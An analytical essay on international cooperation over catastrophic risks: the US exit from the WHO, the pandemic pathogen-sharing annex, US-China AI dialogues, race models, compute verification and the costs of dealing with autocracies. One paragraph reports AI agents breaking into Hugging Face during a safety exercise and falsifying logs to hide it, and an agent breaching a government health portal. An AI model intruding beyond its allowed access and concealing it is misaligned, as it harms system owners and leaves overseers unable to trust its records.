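Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on the same day he began the exit from the Paris Agreement. The American government says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The United States left about $260 million in membership dues unpaid.

The WHO's other members kept it going after the United States announced it would leave, but they did not replace the American money. The United States had given about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than any other government. After the announcement, the WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and prepared to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. The remaining members agreed in May 2025 to raise their compulsory dues by 20%. China promised an extra $500 million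 over five years, or about $100 million a year, compared with the roughly $640 million a year the United States had given.

The loss of expertise and information is harder to measure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one of the few laboratories that analyse influenza samples from around the world for the WHO, and its staff often helped investigate outbreaks abroad. In January 2025 officials told CDC staff to stop working with the WHO, although some contact continued, for example over the choice of flu vaccines. American scientists still publish a great deal, and a new disease in the United States would be hard to hide for long, so an open country outside the WHO may be less dangerous in this respect than a secretive member. But in the first weeks of an outbreak, other countries would lose time if they had to wait for a publication or a leak instead of phoning American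 officials they already knew.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiations that the United States left shortly before the end. Slovakia, under the populist Robert Fico, had insisted on a committee vote the day before, which went 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. The abstainers included Russia, Iran and Egypt, but also Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Israel, so abstention did not follow regime type. Another 59 members, including the United States, did not vote.

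The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and then 60 must ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them in a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Poorer countries want this access guaranteed because during Covid-19 some shared data and then waited months for vaccines.

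Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026) explains in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that African countries and the EU have each proposed a system. Both systems would use a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognized databases and legally binding contracts. The proposals differ on who holds the samples and data, on what terms others can use them, and when a user begins to owe something in return. More than 80 countries, many of them African, have also submitted draft standard contracts. Countries disagree on whether the annex should contain full contracts or only minimum terms, leaving the WHO to negotiate the rest with each company.

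In September negotiators still had not agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though delegates told Ramakrishnan that their positions were converging (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Members now aim to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

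As at COP31, the countries that stayed are divided mainly by wealth. Poor countries fear giving away pathogen samples for nothing, and rich ones want to protect their drug companies and avoid delays to research. The American exit makes this bargain less valuable to both groups. If, for illustration, companies producing 30% of the world's vaccines stayed out, the WHO's 20% would shrink to 14% of world output. An American company could in principle sign a contract with the WHO, but its government might keep the doses at home in an emergency. Washington has also sought pathogen samples directly from African governments in return for health aid. If it gets them that way, it will have less reason to join, and poorer countries will have less to offer everyone else.

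### When a coalition is enough

A coalition can work without a major state if its members can achieve most of the goal themselves and the outsider can't undo their progress. Without the United States, other countries can still make most of the needed emissions cuts, at perhaps 28% higher cost, but they can't if China is absent too. The United States can also partly undo their progress, because its emissions cancel some of their cuts and its tariffs can discourage new ones. Limits on nuclear weapons meet neither condition if the absent state is a main rival.

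Losing a major state harms some parts of pandemic cooperation more than others. Without the United States, the remaining members can still pool vaccines, pay for laboratories and share samples, and they gain something even if only half the world takes part. They can't make up for missing information about an outbreak on American soil, or for a careless laboratory there. Cooperation is indispensable from the country where the next outbreak starts. Nobody can know in advance which country that will be, so there is a strong case for keeping in contact with scientists and health officials in any country outside the group, whatever its government does.

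Even where a coalition is large enough, its rules may stop it from acting, as the consensus rule did in Antalya. Willing countries can avoid this by acting in a smaller group and letting others join later. They have to be prepared to go ahead even if some of them gain less than the outsiders do. This is easiest when the task also serves their own interests, as clean energy does for countries that import oil and gas.

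## Can the United States and China cooperate on AI risks?

A climate coalition can survive the loss of the United States, but an agreement on the most dangerous AI systems would need both the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build nearly all of them. Neither government looks like a promising partner, since China is a closed autocracy and Donald Trump opposes anything that resembles international regulation of AI. The two governments have still reached several understandings on AI since 2024, though most are only a sentence or two long.

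### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round before Joe Biden left office. In Lima that November, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. The commitment was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had already made it in 2022. There is also no public evidence that either side planned to let a machine launch its missiles, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the commitment shallow, though it might make a later change of policy more embarrassing.

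Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Beijing summit led to a Board of Trade for negotiating tariff cuts. In September the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the latest round of trade talks had also included a "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). However, the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

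On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese account the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security before the summit.

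In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

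Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met anyway on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told another interviewer that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

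It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it as due that month. The wider relationship was calm enough for Trump and Xi to plan a fourth meeting in December. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in early December that Washington sought neither China's "strangulation" nor regime change there, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

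### What the announcements leave open

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two governments' September texts together. Those texts are nearly the same, but the accounts of the November summit differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
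| Incident channel | Yes, for "SI incidents" | Yes, for "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Human control (November) | A human must be involved in any major military operation | AI must always remain under human control |

Trump's administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Mint quotes a reply from the Chinese foreign ministry that neither confirmed nor denied the claim that Xi had agreed to the name. Using the term this loosely is harmless unless the two sides later need a definition. Most writing on AI risk uses superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than any human, so a treaty limiting "super intelligence" could be read as covering all AI or only systems that don't exist yet.

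The disagreement over military AI matters more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that Bessent's version appears in no written statement from the summit. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on weapons. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target, and an army could remove the human approval step from its software without moving any equipment.

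The incident channel is better established, because both governments announced it in writing. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, had different ideas. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought one government would probably have to alert the other if an AI agent acting on its own broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

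In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. This incident meets Triolo's definition but perhaps not Chan's, since no hospital or power station stopped working. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal. On a strict reading of Triolo's definition, Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about that breach, although the same agent could presumably have entered a Chinese portal instead.

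The Hugging Face attack also shows how slow an alert might be. It took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A government can't warn its rival about an incident that its companies haven't discovered or reported. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. For the agreement to work, an American president who dislikes regulating AI would have to accept at least this reporting rule.

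Public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert detailed enough to help the other side might reveal what a secret system can do or how poorly its developer protects it, and states resist arms inspectors for much the same reason.

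The Cold War hotline worked in crises, but a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and Beijing has sometimes treated communication as a favour it can withdraw. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Communication about AI emergencies may be more reliable, because a country warned that an AI system is out of control has every reason to read the warning. Chinese and American defence officials have also resumed regular contact, including two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November.

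### A hard case for the pessimists, and for the optimists

The American and Chinese governments fit the pessimists' description about as well as any two could. China's leaders face no competitive elections, and its officials concealed SARS and the early spread of Covid-19. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". At home, Trump says he is open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

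The warning channel that the United States and China set up together is some evidence against the claim that cooperation with non-cooperative governments is impossible. But announcing a channel does not itself reduce risk, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether this one works. Smallpox eradication and the test ban are much better evidence against that claim. The channel is not evidence against the weaker claim that such governments manage only shallow cooperation, since neither side has given up any chips, models or weapons.

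Still, it is hard to blame the shallowness of this cooperation on Chinese autocracy. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Calling for coordination is easy, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But it was the American government that ruled out anything like global governance, and it is far from clear that China would have refused a deeper offer, since nobody has made one.

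The agreement may also depend too much on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and some of their opponents want much stricter AI rules. Yassamin Ansari, the member of Congress who discussed America's return to the climate talks, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A change of government in Washington could therefore make a deep agreement easier to reach, but Beijing would have to believe that the agreement would outlast the next election.

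### Race, lead or bargain?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve together. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees some use in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence.

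His point about the gap is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a government values winning the race at W, an agreement in which both sides hold back at A, and coming second at 0. With probability c, the race ends in a catastrophe that costs each side L. If there is no catastrophe, the government expects to win with probability p. It should then prefer the agreement if

c > (pW − A)/(pW + L).

Let W be 100, A 50 and L 100. If each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, both will race unless they think the risk of catastrophe is above about 6%. (At least one of them must be wrong about its chances, but this is common among rivals.) A government that is 80% sure of winning will race unless it thinks the risk is above about 17%. One that gives itself only a 40% chance prefers the agreement even if the race is safe. On this view, a deal becomes more likely if China concludes that it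 is losing, or if American leaders come to think the race itself is dangerous. The formula doesn't include how either country chooses its rulers, although that could affect the values. A leader who fears domination by a dictatorship would put the value of coming second well below zero. That makes racing less attractive, because he might lose, but only if he trusts the other side to keep the agreement.

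Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for trying to win the AI race in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so even a lead of a year or two could settle the contest. He thinks an arms control agreement between equals would be unstable, because either side could break out of it and gain a large lead before the other caught up. He wants the United States to guard its laboratories against Chinese spies and lead a close alliance of democracies, including Britain for its researchers and Japan and South Korea for their chip industries. He also argues that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work, since the leader could slow down at dangerous moments without losing.

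Aschenbrenner is open to a deal with China once it is clear that the democracies will win. He would offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it gave up its own AI project. He compares part of this offer to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power.

This plan has two weaknesses. First, China would have to trust a promise from a rival that was about to become strong enough to break it, so it might prefer to steal the technology or sabotage the project while it still could. Second, a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and the United States does not seem inclined to do so. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins".

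Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to arguments of this kind in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most intellectual work.) They argue that racing makes catastrophe much more likely because it leaves safety researchers too little time and might tempt a country that expects to lose into a nuclear confrontation. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, because the loser would still have nuclear weapons. They think cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits claimed for racing at much lower risk.

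In the formula, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are claiming that the risk, c, is higher and the value of winning, W, is lower than the racers think. If winning is worth 70 instead of 100, a government that is 80% sure of victory should prefer the agreement once the risk passes about 4%, rather than 17%. Many AI researchers would put the risk of a hurried race above 4%, so on these numbers the argument against racing is stronger. But the formula assumes that both sides keep the agreement. If one side can cheat unnoticed, the agreement is worth much less than 50 to the side that keeps it, and Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden breakout applies again. Much of the dispute over racing therefore depends on whether governments could catch each other cheating.

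### Safety research that rivals can share

Countries can cooperate on technical work before they agree on limits, but some of that work would help the other side build better weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) describes four risks. Joint research could advance harmful capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software.

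They find that the most suitable kinds of work are verification research and shared protocols. Verification research looks for methods such as ways to prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. It teaches the other side little about making models more capable, and a verification method is of limited use to either country unless both trust it. Shared protocols are agreed procedures for doing something safely. The incident channel will need several, starting with standard wording for describing an incident.

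Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models is harder to carry out safely. Two laboratories could safely discuss how many testers they employ, how long they test, and who can stop a release. But a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains questions about building one, and the results show which obstacles the model can overcome. Officials would avoid most of this danger if they exchanged the procedures without the questions, although they would also lose some of the benefit.

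Sharing safety technology with a rival without strengthening its military has a Cold War precedent. In 1962 American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider fitting its own. A lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer without making the warhead more powerful. The best AI safety techniques to share would also reduce risk without adding military power, but it is harder to be sure that they would, because a technique that makes a model obey its developers more reliably also makes it a more useful weapon.

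### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement to limit AI would probably apply to large training runs, because these need equipment that is difficult to hide. Developers train the most capable models by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A data centre with 100,000 such chips draws around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines.

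The amount of computing in a training run is simply the number of chips times their speed times the time they run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips could finish it in a month, while sixteen would need about five years. Inspectors who know where all the large groups of chips are therefore know where a forbidden run could take place.

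They would then have to find out what the chips were doing, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit (2023) described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their snapshots matched the training runs the developer had declared. Suppose a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors checked 300 chips, the chance that they would pick at least one of the guilty ones is

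1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This works however many chips the data centre has, so inspection need not become much more intrusive as the industry grows. However, it does not work for unregistered chips. A thousand smuggled H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts, which a factory could plausibly use for other purposes. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, they could exceed it in a month.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One consists of security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistle-blowers. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they all worked independently, a violation would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a secret data centre would defeat several layers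 at once, because nobody would have fitted its chips with the monitoring devices. The layers that rely on people are the best defence against secret data centres, but they are probably weakest in China, where an engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners could expect a very long prison sentence.

Much of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a serious attempt to fool it, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. The inspecting country must believe that the host hasn't tampered with the equipment, and the host must believe that it isn't being used to steal the model, which may be worth billions of dollars. The American sensor at the Soviet missile factory solved a smaller version of this problem, but it didn't have to monitor something whose software could change overnight.

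Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) that governments need not wait for perfect verification devices, because inspectors with enough access could do much of the verification by visiting data centres. This is technically feasible, but states have been most reluctant to give that kind of access. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would be close to some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world, and the United States rejected verification of the biological weapons ban partly to protect its drug companies. Better devices could make an agreement acceptable to governments that would never accept such visits.

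### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, went further and drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to declare and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a registered facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

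The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with even a tenth as much computing. The limit is so low because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ at the start, about three times GPT-4's total.

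The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A few dozen researchers testing ideas on small computers leave no more trace than most work on biological weapons, and a secretive government could hide them much more easily than a data centre. The ban might still slow research a good deal, because scientists could no longer publish their results or recruit openly.

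Members would go beyond a tariff and cut off outside states' supply of AI chips and the machines for making them. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions", starting with economic penalties and escalating to sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. The justification is that one successful project anywhere could endanger everyone, so members can't leave an outsider alone as they could under a climate treaty.

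Most countries couldn't build such a system without imported chips, so threatening them with force would be unnecessary. The threat would be most dangerous against a nuclear power such as Russia, where bombing a data centre could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. Smaller states might also object that the two governments with the largest AI industries had given themselves the right to decide who else could have one.

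Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist. A warning channel with no agreed definition of an incident is very far from a worldwide ban enforced by military force. The United States and China couldn't safely use force against each other, so the central part of the treaty would have to depend on inspection and on both governments continuing to think that a race would be worse.

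## What are the costs of cooperating with authoritarian governments?

An agreement with an autocracy can reduce a global danger and still harm the people living under that autocracy. It may strengthen the ruler, lead other governments to keep quiet about the ruler's abuses, or let the autocracy's officials weaken the international body that runs the agreement. Some critics also fear that a body strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could itself become a tyranny.

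### Why torturers sign a treaty against torture

The United Nations Convention Against Torture, adopted in 1984, requires its members to outlaw torture and take steps to prevent it. Its committee of experts can consider complaints only against governments that have agreed to let it do so. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships that tortured were more likely to join than those that did not. Between 1985 and 1996, dictatorships that tortured frequently ratified at a rate of 5.8% a year, and those that tortured occasionally at 3.4%. Dictatorships that did not torture did not ratify at all.

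Vreeland thinks political parties explain both the torture and the signing of the Convention Against Torture. When a dictator bans all opposition, fear keeps most people quiet, so the police have less reason to torture. If he allows several parties, more people criticize him, and the police torture some of those who go too far. The parties also press him for concessions, and signing a treaty is an easy one to make. Augusto Pinochet legalized parties in Chile in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next.

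Vreeland estimates that dictatorships with several parties were at least twice as likely as others to sign the UN Convention Against Torture in a given year. They were also twice as likely to go from low to high levels of torture within a year (14% compared with 7%). Closed dictatorships might hide torture better, so he repeated the analysis using only regimes that later allowed parties, whose earlier abuses could then have come to light. The link between parties and torture held, though less firmly in some tests. He concludes that the evidence does not show that such conventions do harm.

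Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that signing helps a dictator only because he intends to break the treaty. The convention allows other countries to prosecute torturers, so a dictator who signs it can no longer count on a comfortable exile. If he goes on torturing anyway, his opponents learn that he means to keep power at any cost, and some of them give up.

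Autocrats who ratify human rights agreements seem to stay in power longer. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) estimates that about 15 in 100 autocrats who have ratified none of 20 such agreements lose power in their fifth year in office, compared with 9 in 100 of those who have ratified half. If the agreements caused the whole difference and these risks were the same every year, ratifying half would extend the average ruler's time in power from about 7 years to 11. He would then have to torture 40% less each year for the total amount of torture under his rule to stay the same.

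That calculation probably exaggerates the harm, because a ruler who falls may be replaced by another torturer. Hollyer and Rosendorff also concede that the treaties may not be what keeps rulers in power, since the toughest rulers may be both the hardest to remove and the most willing to sign.

Abuse is also hard to measure over time. Monitors now look harder for it and count more acts as abuse, so a country's record can seem to get worse when its conduct has not. Fariss (2017) adjusted for this in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* and found that countries that ratified human rights treaties showed more respect for rights. The treaties may not be the reason, since governments that already respect rights may be more willing to ratify. The Journalist's Resource quotes his earlier conclusion that the torture convention is "not merely cover for human rights abusers", which does not rule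 out that some dictators use it as cover.

Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory doesn't apply easily to catastrophic risks. In their theory, signing works as a signal because it makes losing power more dangerous for the dictator personally, and a treaty on missiles or disease reporting usually has no such effect. Vreeland's theory applies more easily, since a ruler could sign a climate treaty to satisfy critics at home and then do little about emissions.

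### What else the ruler gains

According to The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, there is no evidence that authoritarian states receive rewards for signing human rights treaties. Agreements on catastrophic risks can bring much larger rewards, because other governments want something in return. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted many sanctions on Iran and gave it access to frozen assets that the US Treasury estimated at about $50 billion. Critics objected that the money would help the government repress Iranians and arm its allies abroad. But Iran shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium, and inspectors reported that it was keeping to the deal's main limits when the United States left in 2018.

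A ruler can also gain prestige while giving up very little. In Singapore in 2018, Kim Jong Un became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president. He promised to "work toward" denuclearization, with no timetable or inspections.

These costs depend heavily on what the other governments provide in return. An authoritarian government can spend cash on its police, whereas smallpox vaccine protected villagers and gave the government no means of repression. Officials can also limit the costs by signing a technical agreement without a summit and releasing benefits only after inspectors confirm each step. Most people live in autocracies, so refusing an agreement to avoid helping their rulers could leave much of humanity exposed to the catastrophe as well as the repression.

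### The price of silence

Governments that need a partner's help often avoid offending it. In February 2009, on her way to Beijing, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that pressing China on human rights must not interfere with work on the economic crisis, climate change and security.

Silence can also hide the danger that cooperation is meant to reduce. In January 2020 the WHO publicly praised China's openness about Covid-19, while its officials complained in private that Beijing was withholding data, according to recordings that the Associated Press later obtained. The British and American governments had likewise kept quiet about Soviet biological weapons while negotiating with Gorbachev.

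Negotiators don't always have to choose between criticizing a government's abuses and reaching an agreement with it. Reagan raised human rights with Gorbachev throughout the talks that led to the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in December 1986, and the number of Jews it allowed to emigrate rose from under 1,000 that year to about 8,000 the next. In May 1988, Reagan met dissidents in Moscow during the visit when he and Gorbachev brought the treaty into force. Reagan's criticism didn't prevent the treaty, but the reforms don't prove that it worked, because Gorbachev had his own reasons for them.

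The United States and Xi Jinping's government in China issued a joint declaration on climate change in November 2021. The next month, Joe Biden signed a law that bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can show they were made without forced labour. The law affected supplies for solar panels, but the climate talks continued until August 2022, when China suspended them over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

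Smaller countries have less protection from retaliation. After the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 peace prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo, China froze relations with Norway for six years, although the Norwegian government had not chosen the winner. Norway ended the freeze by promising not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. A government can criticise most freely when its partner would also lose a lot if the agreement collapsed.

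### When autocracies help to run the system

In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report that had found possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Autocracies cast most of the votes against the debate, but Indonesia and several other democracies also opposed it. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico abstained, and the motion would have passed if all three had supported it.

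Authoritarian governments can also misuse technical international bodies. Interpol passes requests for arrests between police forces, and China used it to pursue Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany. China has also kept Taiwan out of the WHO's annual assembly since 2017, after eight years in which Taiwan attended as an observer. This weakens the WHO's contact with a place that has good laboratories and many travellers to and from China.

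Autocrats also set up their own international organisations. Observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, have repeatedly approved elections that European observers criticised. A ruler can cite this approval when others accuse him of cheating.

International bodies can resist some of this. Interpol cancelled the notice against Isa in 2018 and now reviews such requests before it publishes them. The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

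Excluding autocracies makes more sense for some bodies than for others. A body that judges human rights can still do useful work without the worst offenders, and may do better if they don't vote. A body that shares news of outbreaks needs the secretive governments most, because it has few other ways to learn what is happening in their hospitals. Tallberg and Vikberg's findings suggest that a specific task gives a body some protection. But they studied formal design, and the WHO publicly praised China in 2020 without needing to change its rules.

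### Could global control become a tyranny?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one day we may draw a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A police system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

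Bostrom argues that a civilization in this position would need extremely effective policing, with surveillance that could catch almost anyone preparing an attack. It would also need global governance strong enough to stop any state from opting out or using the technology itself. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) summarizes him as arguing that less draconian measures would probably not be enough. Bostrom accepts that a tyrant could abuse these powers, and he presents the argument as one consideration to weigh against others.

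The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued, in a chapter for the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited, that a world government could be worse than the risks it was meant to reduce. In his 2005 summary on Econlib, Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live fairly normal lives again after Mao died. In Caplan's view, such regimes soften when new leaders don't share the founder's zeal and when people can see that freer countries are doing better. Under a world government, people would have no freer countries to compare with their own, and new technology might help a ruler live longer or choose more loyal successors.

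In a passage reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about a greater one.

Caplan and Bostrom could agree that both dangers are real and still disagree about what to do. Strong global control is worth having only if

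fall in the chance of devastation × its harm > rise in the chance of lasting tyranny × its harm.

Suppose global control would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 6%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, control is worth having, because the 8-point reduction is larger than the 5-point increase. If lasting tyranny is twice as bad, control is a mistake, because the 5-point increase then counts as 10. Tyranny could be worse because a permanent one would never end, whereas survivors of a devastating attack might rebuild.

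Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on three premises. He takes seriously the possibility of a technology that lets a few people devastate civilization, doubts that milder measures would contain it, and hopes that strong institutions could be kept under control. Caplan has less faith in such institutions and more in "moderation and inaction". Nobody has good evidence on the first premise, because it concerns technologies that don't exist yet.

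Other writers disagree in similar ways. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving abroad, and that global problems can be solved without one. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy puts the chance that a world government would become totalitarian within a century or two at well under 50%, but calls even a small risk alarming. Bostrom's supporters could likewise argue that even a small risk of a black ball is alarming. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, argues that anarchy has risks too.

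Caplan's argument is no reason to oppose smallpox eradication or the test ban, both of which left independent states in place. It is a stronger objection to a global enforcement system that states can't leave, especially if powerful autocracies help run the surveillance.

### Does democracy make catastrophe less likely?

If autocracies are worse at preventing catastrophes, an agreement that keeps one in power could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. Democracies rarely fight one another, which is some reason to think that a more democratic world would be safer. Other evidence is hard to find because human extinction has never happened, so researchers cannot compare how often different political systems lead to it.

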